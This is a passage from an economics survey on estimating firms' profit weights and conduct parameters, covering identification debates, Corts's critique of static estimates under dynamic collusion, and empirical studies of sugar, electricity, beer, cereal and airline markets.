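A change in a rival's cost may reveal the weight. Suppose firm 2's marginal cost rises by 20 while firm 1's stays the same, starting again from a price of 80. Firm 1 raises its price to 81.45 if κ is 0.5 and cost was initially zero, and to 82.67 if κ is zero and cost was initially 20. It raises its price less when the weight is positive because firm 2 now earns a smaller margin on each customer who switches to it. This comparison works only if the researcher can observe a cost change that affects only firm 2, and changes in wages and fuel prices often affect both firms.

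Changes in rivals' products also alter diversion. If a competing carmaker launches a van similar to firm 1's, more of firm 1's lost customers will go to that competitor. The researcher has to assume that the new van doesn't change firm 1's cost of building its own. *A Price-Regression Test of Collusive Conduct* points out that this assumption can fail when the two companies buy parts from the same suppliers. The rival's design may then affect firm 1's price even without collusion.

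Entry by a third firm can reduce diversion between the first two, much like the fall in the cross-price coefficient from 0.5 to 0.4. But firms choose to enter where they expect high demand or low costs, and the researcher may not observe these conditions. Entry can also disrupt collusion, in which case κ changes and the comparison no longer identifies a single weight.

Promotions shift customers between products from week to week, and researchers have used them as instruments in the cereal industry. These researchers have to assume that firms did not time the promotions to coincide with hidden changes in demand or cost.

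An ownership change is useful because it fixes one of the unknowns. If the two firms in the running example merge, the new owner counts both profits in full, so the weight after the merger is one. If the old weight was 0.5 and cost is zero, the price rises from 80 to 100. If the old weight was zero and cost is a constant 20, the price rises from 80 to 110. The merger raises the price less when the firms were already partially colluding.

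This inference depends on the merger leaving costs unchanged. Suppose the two firms had been competing, with a pre-merger weight of zero, and the merger cut marginal cost from 20 to zero. The price would again rise to 100, and a researcher who ignored the cost saving would report a pre-merger weight of 0.5.

Costs can also move the other way. Aryal, Chattopadhyaya and Ciliberto (2025), in *Bridging Quasi-Experimental and Structural Approaches for Robust Evaluation of US Airline Mergers*, studied Southwest's 2011 purchase of AirTran. They estimate that marginal cost rose by about $38 per ticket, or $27 when they gave more weight to comparison routes with similar past fare movements. Fares rose by about $10, even though the airlines priced more competitively after the merger. Someone who assumed constant costs would have attributed the higher fares to weaker competition.

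Aryal and colleagues also note that the comparison markets most like the affected markets may have too little independent variation, while markets with plenty of variation may be too different. When they applied their weighting to the merger of United and Continental, it concentrated on a few routes, and the estimate of how much cost passed through to fares became unstable.

### The dispute over identical products

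In 2012 Jeffrey Perloff and Edward Shen challenged Bresnahan's method in its simplest setting, with identical products, linear demand and linear marginal cost. They argued that without random shocks the variables in the pricing equation are perfectly collinear, meaning each is an exact combination of the others. A researcher could not then separate θ from the slope of marginal cost. Their simulations seemed to confirm this argument. The true θ was 0.5, but the average estimate across 1,000 simulated data sets with almost no random noise was −0.31.

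In *Resolving the Conflict on Conduct Parameter Estimation in Homogeneous Goods Markets*, Matsumura and Otani (2023) found an error in Perloff and Shen's proof that output, output multiplied by the rotation variable, and two cost variables are collinear. The proof established this only by adding a fifth variable, which shifts the level of demand and does not belong in the pricing equation. If that variable does shift demand and moves independently of the others, the original four variables are not collinear.

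The simulations had left out the demand shifter, so demand rotated but never shifted independently, much as in the running example when only the cross-price coefficient changes. Perloff and Shen were right about that special case, and more data did not help. When Matsumura and Otani repeated the simulations with 1,000 markets per data set instead of 50, the average estimate was still −0.18.

With the shifter restored, the typical error in θ, which must lie between 0 and 1, fell to 0.001 in data sets of only 50 markets, provided the shocks to demand and cost were tiny. With larger shocks, the results depended heavily on sample size. Prices in these simulations average about 6. When the shocks had a standard deviation of 0.5, the typical error was 0.35 with 50 markets and 0.06 with 1,000. When the standard deviation was 2, the estimates from 50 markets were useless, and the typical error was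 still 0.25 with 1,000 markets.

In *Challenges in Statistically Rejecting the Perfect Competition Hypothesis Using Imperfect Competition Data* (2023), Matsumura and Otani report other simulations that help explain why several studies could not reject perfect competition in industries that probably did not have it. David Genesove and Wallace Mullin, studying American sugar refining, calculated a θ of about 0.1 directly from cost records. Bresnahan's method gave 0.04, which they could not statistically distinguish from zero with 97 observations. Matsumura and Otani calculate that detecting a θ of 0.1 takes 100 times as many markets as detecting a θ of 1 with the same reliability. With five Cournot competitors and 1,000 markets, their simulated tests still rejected perfect competition less than 80% of the time, however strongly demand rotated.

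### What kind of rotation is enough

Lawrence Lau extended Bresnahan's argument in 1982 to demand and cost curves of any shape. Lau claimed that, apart from one special form of demand, θ is impossible to recover if and only if demand is separable. Demand is separable when all the variables that move it act through a single index, so that a researcher could replace them with one number.

In *Revisiting the Identification of the Conduct Parameter in Homogeneous Goods Markets*, Matsumura and Otani (2026) find a gap in Lau's proof and offer a counterexample. The price is Q + r(1 − Q), where Q is output and r is an index greater than one. At an output of one half, a cartel's marginal revenue is 1 for any r. If costs lead the cartel to produce that amount, a change in r changes the price but not output. Firms that took the price as given would have changed their output, so the researcher can rule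 out perfect competition even though demand depends on only one index.

Their theorem replaces separability with a simpler condition. They conclude that, excluding one special form of demand, the researcher can recover θ and the cost curve if and only if changes in demand can alter the slope and the intercept of the demand curve together.

That seems too generous when the cost curve can take any shape. Suppose the price is X(10 − Q), where Q is output and the single variable X changes both the slope and the intercept of demand, and price-taking firms have a marginal cost of Q. When X is 0.25, price and output are both 2. When X is 0.5, both are 3.33. A cartel with a marginal cost of Q(10 − 2Q)/(10 − Q) would choose the same outputs, because its marginal revenue and marginal cost would both be 1.5 in the first case and 1.67 in the second. Such a cost curve exists as long as each value of X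 leads to a different output, and the same construction works if an observed input price also shifts cost.

A researcher with only one source of demand variation therefore needs either a case like the counterexample, where output happens to stay constant, or an assumption about the shape of the cost curve, such as linearity. Without either, it is safer to follow Lau's older advice that demand should vary in at least two independent ways.

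That requirement also applies to differentiated products, as the running example showed when only the cross-price coefficient varied. The theorems do not apply directly, because they concern a single market price and total output, while a profit weight depends on how customers move between particular products. The discouraging sample sizes do not apply directly either. Matsumura and Otani note that researchers studying identical products can use only demand rotations, whereas those studying differentiated products can also use changes in the number and characteristics of products.

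## What static estimates recover when firms collude dynamically

The methods in the last section estimate one profit weight for all markets and periods. But when the threat of a price war holds prices up, the weight may fall whenever demand is temporarily high. Corts (1999), in *Conduct parameters and the measurement of market power*, argued that the usual estimates are then misleading, because they measure how much markups change with demand, but researchers interpret them as the level of markups.

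### Collusion that looks like competition

In the running example with a discount factor of 0.3 and a demand level of either 80 or 120 in each period, the threat of permanent reversion lets the firms charge 18.39 more than the Bertrand-Nash price in both states. An outsider sees only prices and sales.

| | Low demand | High demand |
|---|---|---|
| Price | 71.72 | 98.39 |
| Sales per firm | 44.14 | 70.81 |

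Suppose the researcher knows the demand equations exactly and correctly believes that marginal cost is constant. The profit-weight model then says

p = c + q/(1 − 0.5κ).

Between the two states, price and sales both rise by 26.67. The model can match this only if 1/(1 − 0.5κ) equals 1, so κ must be zero. Subtracting sales from price then gives a marginal cost of 27.6 in both states. The model fits perfectly, and the researcher concludes that the firms are in Bertrand-Nash competition, with markups of 44.14 and 70.81.

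In fact cost is zero, so the markups are 71.72 and 98.39, and the true weights are 0.77 and 0.56. The mistake arises because a constant price elevation has the same effect on price as a higher cost. A Bertrand-Nash firm with marginal cost c charges (a + c)/1.5 in this market, so a cost of 27.6 would also raise its price by 18.39 at every level of demand.

The incentive constraint produces this pattern. If a firm cuts its price by t, it earns (p − t)(q + t), which is highest when t = (p − q)/2, so the most it can gain by undercutting is (p − q)²/4. When the constraint binds, this gain equals the present value of the later losses, which is 190 whatever today's demand is. So p − q must be the same in both states, and a researcher who assumes κ = 0 would calculate p − q as marginal cost.

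To detect the error, the researcher would need outside evidence on cost, such as a list of ingredients that plainly cost less than 27.6. A third or fourth level of demand would give the same cost estimate of 27.6, provided the firms stayed below the monopoly price. A change in the cross-price coefficient revealed the weight in the last section, but it would not help here if it were temporary and did not help the firms predict later demand. The gain from undercutting would still be (p − q)²/4, and the firms would still have to keep it at the same level in every period.

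### When the estimate is right

*Biases in Static Oligopoly Models* (Kim and Knittel, 2004) sets out the algebra behind Corts's argument. In the static model, the markup is proportional to sales as long as the slope of demand stays the same, so a graph of markups against sales is a straight line through the origin. The extra markup per extra unit sold then equals the ratio of markup to sales, and a researcher who can observe only the extra markup per extra unit can safely use it in place of that ratio.

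A binding incentive constraint adds a term to the pricing condition, so the line relating the markup to sales may no longer pass through the origin. In the example, the markup rises by 1 for each extra unit sold, but the ratio of the markup to sales is 1.62 when demand is low and 1.39 when it is high. The static estimate is correct only if the increase in the markup per extra unit sold equals the ratio of the markup to sales.

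The static and dynamic models agree if the firms are patient enough to charge the monopoly price at all times. The next table reports a constant profit weight and a constant cost fitted to the best collusive prices at several discount factors.

| Discount factor δ | True κ, low demand | True κ, high demand | Estimated κ | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0 | 9.0 |
| 0.3 | 0.77 | 0.56 | 0 | 27.6 |
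| 0.4 | 0.95 | 0.71 | 0 | 37.2 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.85 | 0.46 | 27.9 |
| 0.61 or more | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

At a δ of 0.4, the firms charge 98% of the monopoly price when demand is low, but the estimated profit weight is still zero. The weight starts to rise only once the firms can charge the full monopoly price when demand is low.

The estimate is also correct if the differences in demand are permanent. Suppose the same two firms, with a δ of 0.3, serve one city where the demand level is always 80 and another where it is always 120, and treat the cities separately. They charge 68.05 in the first and 102.07 in the second. A researcher who compared the two cities would find a weight of 0.65 and a cost of zero, both correct. So the same firms making the same threat can appear to have a weight of 0.65 or zero, depending on whether the researcher compares large and small cities or busy and slow months.

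The bias can also go the other way. In the special case Rotemberg and Saloner described, a boom makes cheating less tempting, so the weight would rise with demand and the estimate would tend to be too high. Corts examined the problem analytically and in simulations of a dynamic oligopoly, and concluded that the mismeasurement "can be quite severe".

### Conduct as a description

Bresnahan defends conduct parameters as descriptions of how firms behave, whatever the firms believe, which seems to avoid any dispute about repeated games. In *Testing static oligopoly models*, Genesove and Mullin (1998) quote his phrase for what such a parameter measures, "the average collusiveness of conduct". They explain that if an industry alternated between perfect competition and perfect collusion, it would be reasonable to report an average of 0.5. That average would still describe the industry, even though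 it would predict the price badly in every period.

This defends the parameter well, but not the usual way of estimating it. In the example with fluctuating demand, the two true weights average about 0.66. Someone who knew the firms' costs could calculate that average and use it as a fair summary, but the usual estimator gives zero.

A varying weight causes this problem only if it is correlated with the instruments, which is how Genesove and Mullin restate Corts's objection. If the weight moved between 0.77 and 0.56 at random, regardless of demand, a researcher using demand as an instrument would estimate a weight of 0.67 and a cost of zero. In a repeated game, however, the weight usually is correlated with the instruments, because the demand changes that researchers use as instruments also change the temptation to cheat.

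### Puller's adjustment

Puller's separate constant for each period, described earlier, is meant to absorb the term that the static pricing equation omits. The estimate of conduct then comes from differences between firms within a period. If firms take the price as given, a firm's markup is unrelated to its output. In Cournot competition, firms with larger output have larger markups, and if firms count one another's revenue in full, the markup rises more steeply with output, by a factor equal to the number of firms.

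The researcher therefore needs many periods of output data for each firm that might be colluding, not just industry totals, and some way to account for differences in the firms' marginal costs. If the firms are not colluding, the period constants should be close to zero, so the same equation covers both cases.

But Puller derives the equation for identical firms, whose outputs would not differ within a period, so the constants would absorb all the variation. The same is true in the running example, where both firms always charge the same price. If the firms differ, the method can use differences in their outputs, but it also depends more heavily on the claim that the missing term is the same for all of them. That claim is doubtful for differentiated products, because in Fan and Sullivan's model the term generally varies across firms and markets.

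Puller also warns that the adjustment covers only efficient collusion, in which firms earn as much as the threat of punishment allows.

### Sugar refining

Testing the static method in practice requires an industry with known costs. Genesove and Mullin used American sugar refining from 1890 to 1914. Refiners needed 1.075 pounds of raw sugar to make a pound of refined sugar, and a trade journal published the prices of both. Other variable costs were about 26 cents per hundred pounds, according to refiners' testimony and later government audits. Genesove and Mullin calculated the markup directly from these figures. Multiplying the markup, as a share of price, by the elasticity of demand gives θ, Bresnahan's conduct parameter.

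They then estimated θ again without the cost records. They used the variation from fruit canning, which raised the demand for sugar every summer and made it less sensitive to price. The table gives the results for linear demand, with average markups calculated from the costs and average prices.

| | From cost records | Estimated without them |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct parameter θ | 0.107 | 0.038 |
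| Raw sugar per pound of refined sugar | 1.075 pounds | 1.052 pounds |
| Other costs per hundred pounds | 26 cents | 47 cents |
| Average markup per hundred pounds | 22 cents | 9 cents |

Genesove and Mullin regard this as largely a success, because both values of θ are far closer to competition than to monopoly. On a scale from 0 to 1, an error of 0.07 is small. But the estimated markup is less than half the true one, and the rest is mistaken for cost, as in the numerical example.

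The cause also looks similar. In the canning season, a monopolist facing the estimated demand curves would have raised the price by about $1.05 per hundred pounds, and refiners with a constant θ of 0.10 would have raised it by about 19 cents. The actual rise was 8 cents, and this small response led to a low estimate of market power. The θ calculated from cost records was 0.16 in the second quarter but only 0.08 in the third, when canning was at its height. Rotemberg and Saloner's theory would predict this fall, although Genesove and Mullin caution that it may be an artefact of treating the third quarter as the whole high season. The markup as a share of price was about 6% in both quarters.

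The method was better at detecting large changes in conduct. New refineries set off price wars in the early 1890s and again from 1898 to 1900. According to the cost records, θ was 0.129 in normal times and fell by 0.127 during the wars. The static method estimated θ at 0.046 in normal times and its fall at 0.112. It also detected a long decline in market power as the dominant company, American Sugar Refining, lost its share of capacity. But in one version of that exercise, the estimates implied that a pound of refined sugar needed only 0.82 pounds of raw sugar, which is physically impossible.

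Sugar was also an easy test of the method, because conduct in the industry was not far from competitive. Genesove and Mullin report Corts's view that the method performs poorly only when conduct is far from competitive.

### California electricity

California opened its wholesale electricity market to competition in 1998. Engineers know how much gas each power plant burns per unit of electricity, so Kim and Knittel could compare estimated and measured conduct in 21,214 hours up to 2000. Five large companies of similar size owned most of the gas-fired plants. Households paid a fixed rate, so total demand hardly responded to the wholesale price. The demand left for the five companies therefore depended on how much imports, hydroelectric dams and other competing suppliers provided at each price.

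Kim and Knittel modelled that supply in three ways, all of them common in applied work.

| Assumed supply from other producers | Measured θ | Estimated θ |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity linear in price | 0.070 | 0.063 |
| Log of quantity linear in log of price | 0.073 | 0.226 |
| Quantity linear in log of price | 0.071 | 0.162 |

The choice hardly affects the measured value, but it more than triples the estimate. The linear version is almost exactly right, yet a researcher without cost data could not have known to trust it.

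Even the linear version was accurate only on average. The price averaged about $45 per megawatt-hour, and the measured markup averaged 13% of the price. The errors in the marginal cost estimates averaged about $2, but their standard deviation was $29 and some hourly errors exceeded $200. The linear estimates of θ rose from −0.04 in 1998 to 0.06 in 2000, while the measured θ barely moved. In the linear estimates, market power peaked on weekends, but in the cost data it peaked on weekday afternoons. Supplying some of the true cost coefficients did not generally help. In the linear version, using the correct relation between cost and output moved the estimate of θ from 0.063 to 0.130, further from the measured value.

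Kim and Knittel read their results as support for Corts, but the support is weaker than it looks because his argument does not explain why the answer should depend so much on the assumed shape of supply. Puller, in *Pricing and Firm Conduct in California's Deregulated Electricity Market*, tests this more directly with output and cost data for each of the five companies. Between five and six in the evening, actual prices averaged $16 above the competitive level and $52 below the joint monopoly level, but only $3 above the five-firm Cournot price. When Puller added the adjustment for efficient collusion, his conduct estimates were very similar to those from the static model, so the incentive constraint seems to have mattered little in this market.

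The two studies also differ on the benchmark. Five equal Cournot firms would have a θ of 0.2, whereas Kim and Knittel measured about 0.1 even in weekday peak hours. The studies measured costs differently, covered different hours and made different assumptions about the other suppliers. Kim and Knittel's original cost figure was higher than the price in 45% of the hours, probably because companies keep plants running at a loss to avoid the expense of restarting them. In those hours, Kim and Knittel lowered the cost to match the price. If the true θ was nearer 0.2, the two estimates that they count as large errors, 0.226 and 0.162, were more accurate than they thought.

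In other comparisons of this kind, the estimated θ is sometimes too low and sometimes too high. Kim and Knittel cite Catherine Wolfram's work on British electricity, where the estimated θ was 0.012 and the measured θ was 0.052. For American whiskey in the late nineteenth century, Karen Clay and Werner Troesken estimated θ at 0.173, while the measured value was 0.086. A researcher therefore can't correct a static estimate simply by raising it.

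### From sugar and electricity to differentiated products

Sugar and electricity are homogeneous goods. Grocers sold refined sugar from barrels without naming the refiner, and a megawatt-hour is the same whoever generates it. The studies tested estimates of θ, not of a profit weight, and for identical firms that choose quantities the two are related by

κ = (nθ − 1)/(n − 1),

where n is the number of firms. The sugar industry averaged six firms, so a θ of 0.10 corresponds to a κ of about −0.08. (This is only a rough conversion, because one of the six had most of the market.) For California's five companies, a θ of 0.07 corresponds to about −0.16. Both industries were more competitive on average than Cournot's model predicts, and Genesove and Mullin think the threat of new refineries and imports kept sugar prices down. These checks therefore say little about how accurately the method would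 measure a weight of 0.5.

The sugar and electricity studies do not test the part of the model that depends on product differentiation, because those markets have no diversion ratios to estimate and no profit on a rival's brand that a firm might count as partly its own. Genesove and Mullin note that a freely estimated θ does not help predict where firms will place new products in such markets. The closest evidence comes from Fan and Sullivan's simulations of firms selling differentiated products, in which assuming a constant profit weight produced the largest errors in estimated costs when collusion was partial.

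Corts's mechanism also applies to differentiated products, as the numerical example at the start of this section shows. But studies of these products can also use differences between markets, such as which brands compete in a city or which airlines serve a route, and these differences often last for years. Suppose the two firms in the running example, with a δ of 0.3, serve one market where the cross-price coefficient is always 0.5 and another where it is always 0.2, and treat the two markets separately. The true weights are 0.65 and 0.62. Fitting one weight and one cost to both markets gives a κ of 0.66 and a cost of −0.5, which is close to the truth.

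With equal firms and linear demand, then, lasting differences between markets distort estimates of κ much less than temporary changes in demand do. Corts's objection applies more strongly to an estimate that relies on seasonal demand or weekly promotions than to one that relies on how the set of competing products differs between cities.

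## Estimated profit weights in beer, cereal, airlines and ice cream

In June 2008 the US Department of Justice allowed the country's second- and third-largest brewers to combine their American operations in a joint venture called MillerCoors, expecting the cost savings to outweigh any harm to competition. That autumn MillerCoors raised its prices, and so did its larger rival, Anheuser-Busch InBev (ABI), which had no part in the venture. The best-known estimate of a profit weight comes from an attempt to explain ABI's increase. The estimate relies on a lasting change in the industry instead of seasonal swings in demand, so it avoids the most direct form of Corts's objection, but it requires strong assumptions.

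### Beer

Miller and Weinberg (2017), in *Understanding the Price Effects of the MillerCoors Joint Venture*, asked whether ABI was only responding to a rival's higher prices, as a competing firm would. An earlier draft, *The Market Power Effects of a Merger* (Miller and Weinberg, 2016), gives an example with three equal firms that each charge 1.00. If two of them merge and all firms keep competing, the merged firms charge 1.06 and the third charges 1.01. If the merged company and the third firm also put a weight of κ = 0.5 on each other's profits, the prices are 1.10 and 1.07. The outsider's price is therefore more informative about κ than the merged firms' prices are, and in the beer industry the outsider is ABI.

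The data are supermarket prices and sales for 13 leading beer brands in 39 American regions from 2001 to 2011. Adjusted for inflation, prices fell gradually for seven years, then rose by about 6% at both MillerCoors and ABI, and by about as much relative to the imported brands of Grupo Modelo and Heineken. Supermarkets account for only 20% of the beer sold in shops, according to Miller and Weinberg's *Supplement to “Understanding the Price Effects of the MillerCoors Joint Venture”* (2017), but drugstore prices rose similarly.

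In the model, every brewer puts zero weight on its rivals' profits until the venture. Afterwards ABI and MillerCoors put a common weight κ on each other's profits, while Modelo and Heineken keep their weights at zero. Miller and Weinberg first estimated demand, letting tastes for price, calories and imports vary with income. For any κ, the demand equations and the pricing formula then give a marginal cost for each product in each region and month. They chose the κ at which ABI's unexplained costs changed by the same average amount as the importers' from before the venture to after it. They let MillerCoors's costs fall by any amount, because the venture was supposed to reduce them.

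The preferred estimate of κ is 0.264. Its standard error of 0.073 implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.12 to 0.41. Other versions of the demand model with varied tastes gave values from 0.249 to 0.342, and a simpler one gave 0.376. (The text of the published supplement mentions a baseline of 0.241, but its tables fit 0.264. Making demand 10% less sensitive to price lowers the estimate to 0.238, and making it 10% more sensitive raises it to 0.289.)

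Miller and Weinberg then simulated the same years with κ set to zero. Actual prices were 6% to 8% higher than the simulated ones, and markups were 17% to 18% higher. ABI's estimated markup on a 12-pack of Bud Light rose from $3.52 to $4.24. The markup on Coors Light rose more, from $2.36 to $4.14, because its cost also fell by about 14%, compared with the 11% the trade press had predicted. In the 2016 draft, these cost savings roughly cancel the price increase that the merger would have caused without coordination. Consumers lost because the two brewers coordinated, but the combined gains of brewers and consumers still rose.

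The estimate depends on how readily drinkers switch between domestic and imported beer. If the demand model overestimates that switching, it underestimates how many Miller drinkers would turn to Budweiser, and therefore how much ABI would have raised its price without coordination. In the supplement, Miller and Weinberg tested the extreme case in which nobody switches between domestic and imported beer. The estimated weight fell by a third to 0.176, still clearly above zero.

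If the profit weight was zero after the venture, the model can explain the price of Budweiser only if ABI's marginal cost rose by about 13%. Miller and Weinberg found nothing in the company's public documents to support such a rise. This evidence against a zero weight does not depend on the exact value of κ, but it does depend on the demand estimates.

A larger uncertainty comes from the assumption that the brewers competed fully before 2008. Miller and Weinberg need this starting level because comparing two periods reveals only a change in conduct, which they then turn into a weight. Their reply to Corts, that his critique does not apply because they don't infer κ from how prices respond to demand, does not remove this need.

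In the running example, assuming the wrong starting weight distorts the later estimate. Suppose the true weight rises from 0.4 to 0.6 while marginal cost stays at zero, so the price rises from 76.92 to 83.33. A researcher who assumes a weight of zero in the first period calculates a marginal cost of 15.38. With the same cost in the second period, the price of 83.33 implies a weight of 0.28. This estimate is less than half the true weight of 0.6 and larger than the true change of 0.2.

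Miller and Weinberg also need the importers to be a good control group, because hidden cost changes bias the estimate of κ unless they affect ABI and the importers equally. If a weaker peso had reduced Modelo's brewing costs in dollars, for instance, ABI's prices would have risen relative to Modelo's for a reason unrelated to coordination, and the estimate would be too high. It would also be too high if ABI's marginal cost rose with output, because gaining customers from MillerCoors would then have raised ABI's costs. Miller and Weinberg assumed constant marginal cost and saw little sign that ABI was short of capacity.

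They raise other explanations themselves. The venture coincided with a recession, which might have enabled the coordination without the merger, because in Rotemberg and Saloner's theory weak demand makes high prices easier to sustain. Prices stayed high during the recovery, which counts against this idea but doesn't rule it out. Retailers' expectations might also have led the brewers to match each other's prices, in which case more of the merger's ordinary effect would appear in ABI's prices.

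Signalling is harder to dismiss. If brewers are unsure of each other's costs, a brewer that charges a high price today looks like a high-cost firm. Its rivals then expect it to stay expensive and charge more themselves, so every brewer has a reason to price above the Bertrand-Nash level. This incentive can be strong with few firms but is weak with many, so a merger can strengthen it. Sweeting, Tao and Yao (2021), in *Dynamic Oligopoly Pricing with Asymmetric Information*, fitted such a model to the beer industry and found that it could explain both the higher prices after 2008 and how prices moved over time. A researcher would still estimate a positive κ in this model, even though no brewer threatens to punish another.

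ABI's internal documents, made public in a later antitrust case, are more consistent with coordination. They list "yielding the highest level of followership in the short-term" among the company's pricing goals. Miller and Weinberg, with Gloria Sheu, later replaced the profit weight with an explicit model of price leadership.

*Can Merger Remedies Cause More Harm than Good?* (Delaprez, 2025) extends the beer estimates to a third company, the smaller brewer NAB. NAB received the Labatt brand in the United States as a condition of approval for the 2008 merger of Anheuser-Busch and InBev. Using data from 2007 to 2010, the paper estimates a weight slightly above 0.3 between ABI and MillerCoors, close to the earlier estimate, and a single weight slightly above 0.6 between each of them and NAB.

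The higher weight does not mean that NAB matters more to ABI's prices. In early 2008 Labatt Blue had 1.3% of beer revenue and Bud Light had 12.2%, so few of Bud Light's lost customers would have gone to Labatt, and ABI had little diverted profit to take into account. The weight matters much more for Labatt's price, because most drinkers who leave a small brand go to the large ones. Delaprez does find that Labatt's price rose relative to the prices of brewers that took no part in the mergers or the sale.

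Delaprez calculates that coordination cancelled between 80% and 133% of the benefit that consumers would otherwise have gained from the sale of Labatt. At the top of that range, the sale left consumers worse off. But the study has no independent evidence of coordination, and Delaprez acknowledges that the sellers may have picked a buyer with its own reasons to raise prices, such as a different strategy or better negotiators.

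### Cereal

A researcher with a variable that shifts markups month after month does not need to assume a starting level. Michel, Paz y Miño and Weiergraeber used promotions of rival cereals as that variable in *Estimating industry conduct using promotion data* (2024), which studies the American cereal industry between 1991 and 1996. In January 1993 Kraft Foods, the owner of Post, bought Nabisco's cereals. In the spring of 1996 the manufacturers suddenly cut their wholesale prices by almost 10% on average, in what the business press called a price war.

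The data come from 58 stores of Dominick's, a Chicago supermarket chain, and cover 27 brands from six manufacturers. They include the prices Dominick's paid as well as those it charged, so the researchers could study the manufacturers' margins directly.

A promotion of Kellogg's Raisin Bran draws more customers away from Post's Raisin Bran than from Quaker Oats. If Post competes, it has a reason to cut its wholesale price in response, but if it puts a positive weight on Kellogg's profit, it has less reason to cut and might even charge more. The researchers therefore counted the promotions of rival cereals with similar sugar or fibre content. Manufacturers and retailers agree on promotions months ahead, because they have to print brochures and arrange extra stock, while wholesale prices can still change. The promotions can therefore serve as instruments, because one planned in January can't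 be a response to an unexpected cost increase in April.

Michel, Paz y Miño and Weiergraeber's 2023 draft of the article contains these estimates:

| Period | One weight for all firms | Kellogg's and General Mills | Smaller firms | Median wholesale margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before October 1993 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 41% |
| October 1993 to January 1996 | 0.18 | 0.46 | −0.06 | 19% |
| From February 1996 | −1.42 | −1.38 | −1.38 | 5% |

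The margins are from the version with one weight, and the last row has only one weight for all firms in either version. In the first period, margins were about twice what Bertrand-Nash pricing would have produced. In the second, the common weight of 0.18 is not statistically different from zero, although the two market leaders still priced above the competitive level. The published article's abstract describes the same pattern, and Delaprez quotes a published range of 0.178 to 0.719, which matches the positive common and first-period weights in the draft.

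The draft also uses a simulation to separate the effect of the merger from that of the change in conduct. If the merger had not happened but conduct had changed as estimated, wholesale prices would have been only 0.5% lower. If the weight had stayed at 0.64, they would have been 6.8% higher. Michel and colleagues do not claim that the merger caused the weight to fall. *Unpacking market power* (2025), a summary from CRA, the consultancy where Michel works, is subtitled "Why industry prices fell following a merger". This is misleading, because the draft reports that most prices rose slightly after the merger and fell only in the price war three years later. The large fall before 1996 was in the estimated margins.

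The weight of −1.42 is hard to take literally, because in the running example it would mean a price of 45.21, about a third below the Bertrand-Nash price. The researchers suggest that the price war was a temporary punishment, as in a stick-and-carrot strategy, and they point to reports that cereal prices rose again a few months after their data end. But two members of Congress had started a campaign against high cereal prices in 1995 and revived it just before the 1996 cuts. A negative weight alone can't show whether firms are punishing each other or responding to public pressure.

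#### Why an earlier draft found the opposite

In *Estimating Industry Conduct in Differentiated Products Markets*, Michel and Weiergraeber (2018) studied the same merger with data from the same supermarket chain and concluded that coordination increased afterwards. Both versions use rivals' promotions as instruments.

| | 2018 draft | 2023 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Weight before the merger | 0.28 | 0.64 |
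| Weight after the merger | 0.45 | 0.18 |
| Weight in the price war | About 0 | −1.42 |
| Values allowed | 0 to 1 | Any |
| Start of the post-merger period | January 1993 | October 1993 |
| Start of the price war | After April 1996 | February 1996 |
| Retailer's markup | Chosen by the retailer | Fixed in advance |
| Manufacturers' choice | Average wholesale price | Wholesale price before promotional discounts |

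The range of allowed values seems to matter most. In a footnote to the 2023 draft, Michel and colleagues report that they also tried restricting the weights to between 0 and 1. The price-war weight then stayed at 0, and the post-merger weight often reached 1. This restriction alone therefore reverses the main result, even with the new dates and the new treatment of retailers. The reason is probably that all three periods share one cost equation. If a negative weight can't account for the very low prices of 1996, low costs have to, and this changes the estimated costs and markups for earlier years.

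Ruling out negative weights looked harmless in 2018. According to the earlier draft, there was no evidence that firms in this industry were trying to hurt each other. Allowing negative weights is the better choice, because a model should not rule out a result that the data may favour. But the estimate for 1993 to 1995 then depends on how the model accounts for a few unusual months in 1996.

The new dates may also have contributed. Kellogg's and Ralston raised their prices soon after the merger. The 2018 draft counts the first nine months after the merger towards the post-merger weight, but the 2023 draft counts them towards the pre-merger weight, because statistical tests found stronger evidence of a change in October 1993 than in January.

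Outside evidence on costs does not settle the matter, because each draft found some support for a different path of costs. In the 2018 draft, estimated marginal costs roughly follow the prices of grain and energy, which fell during the first four years and rose sharply at the end. In the 2023 draft, the estimated cost rises from 9.6 cents per ounce before October 1993 to 12.5 cents afterwards, and Michel and colleagues cite public remarks by Kellogg's that its production costs were increasing. The two cost measures differ slightly, because the later one includes discounts that manufacturers paid for promotions.

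Corts's objection also applies to promotions, because they change demand only briefly. The 2018 draft argues that it avoids the objection by estimating a structural model. This is unconvincing because the model itself assumes a constant weight within each period. The 2023 draft is more careful and accepts that the weights only approximate a repeated game.

Both drafts also assume that Post and Nabisco counted each other's profits in full as soon as they merged. Michel (2016), in *Identification and Estimation of Intra-Firm and Industry Competition via Ownership Change*, had found that the two businesses took about two years to come close to doing so. The error is probably small for the industry as a whole, because Nabisco sold less than 2% of the cereal in the sample.

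### Airlines

The cereal researchers let the weight change from one period to the next. Federico Ciliberto and Jonathan Williams, in a 2014 study of American airlines, let it change from one pair of firms to another. They wanted to know whether airlines that meet on many routes compete less hard. Instead of estimating a separate weight for each pair, they made the weight a function of multimarket contact, which depends on how many routes both airlines serve:

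κ₁₂ = f(contact between airlines 1 and 2).

This greatly reduces the number of unknowns, but it assumes that every pair with the same contact has the same weight. Michel and colleagues point out that it also assumes the relation stays the same over time.

Meeting the same rivals on several routes can matter because an airline that undercuts on one route risks a fare war on all the others. This makes collusion easier when the routes differ and the threat of a fare war is more than enough to prevent undercutting on one of them. If two routes are identical, an airline that undercuts on both doubles its gain and its later losses, so the sustainable fares stay the same.

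Suppose two airlines face the demand of the running example on each of two routes. Their discount factor is 0.6 on the first route but only 0.2 on the second, because the second may soon close. If they treat the routes separately, they can charge the monopoly fare of 100 on the first and 78.79 on the second. An airline that undercuts on the first route gains 625 but later loses 833, which is 208 more than is needed to deter it. If undercutting on either route leads to retaliation on both, the airlines can use this excess to support a fare of 91.16 on the second route. The profit weight there rises from 0.46 to 0.81.

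Ciliberto and Williams inferred the relation by comparing fares across routes. If fares exceed the Bertrand-Nash level by more where the airlines have more contact, the function slopes upwards. The comparison may be biased because airlines choose their routes. Two carriers may both fly between a pair of cities because demand there is strong for reasons the researcher can't observe, and strong demand also raises fares.

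The number of gates an airline leases at an airport helps with this problem. An airline with many gates is more likely to serve routes from that airport, and its leases make it hard to add or give up gates in the short term. Gate numbers therefore predict where airlines meet but don't respond to current demand or costs. They are an imperfect instrument because an airline with many gates can also offer more flights and better connections, which passengers value. The demand equations have to account for that separately.

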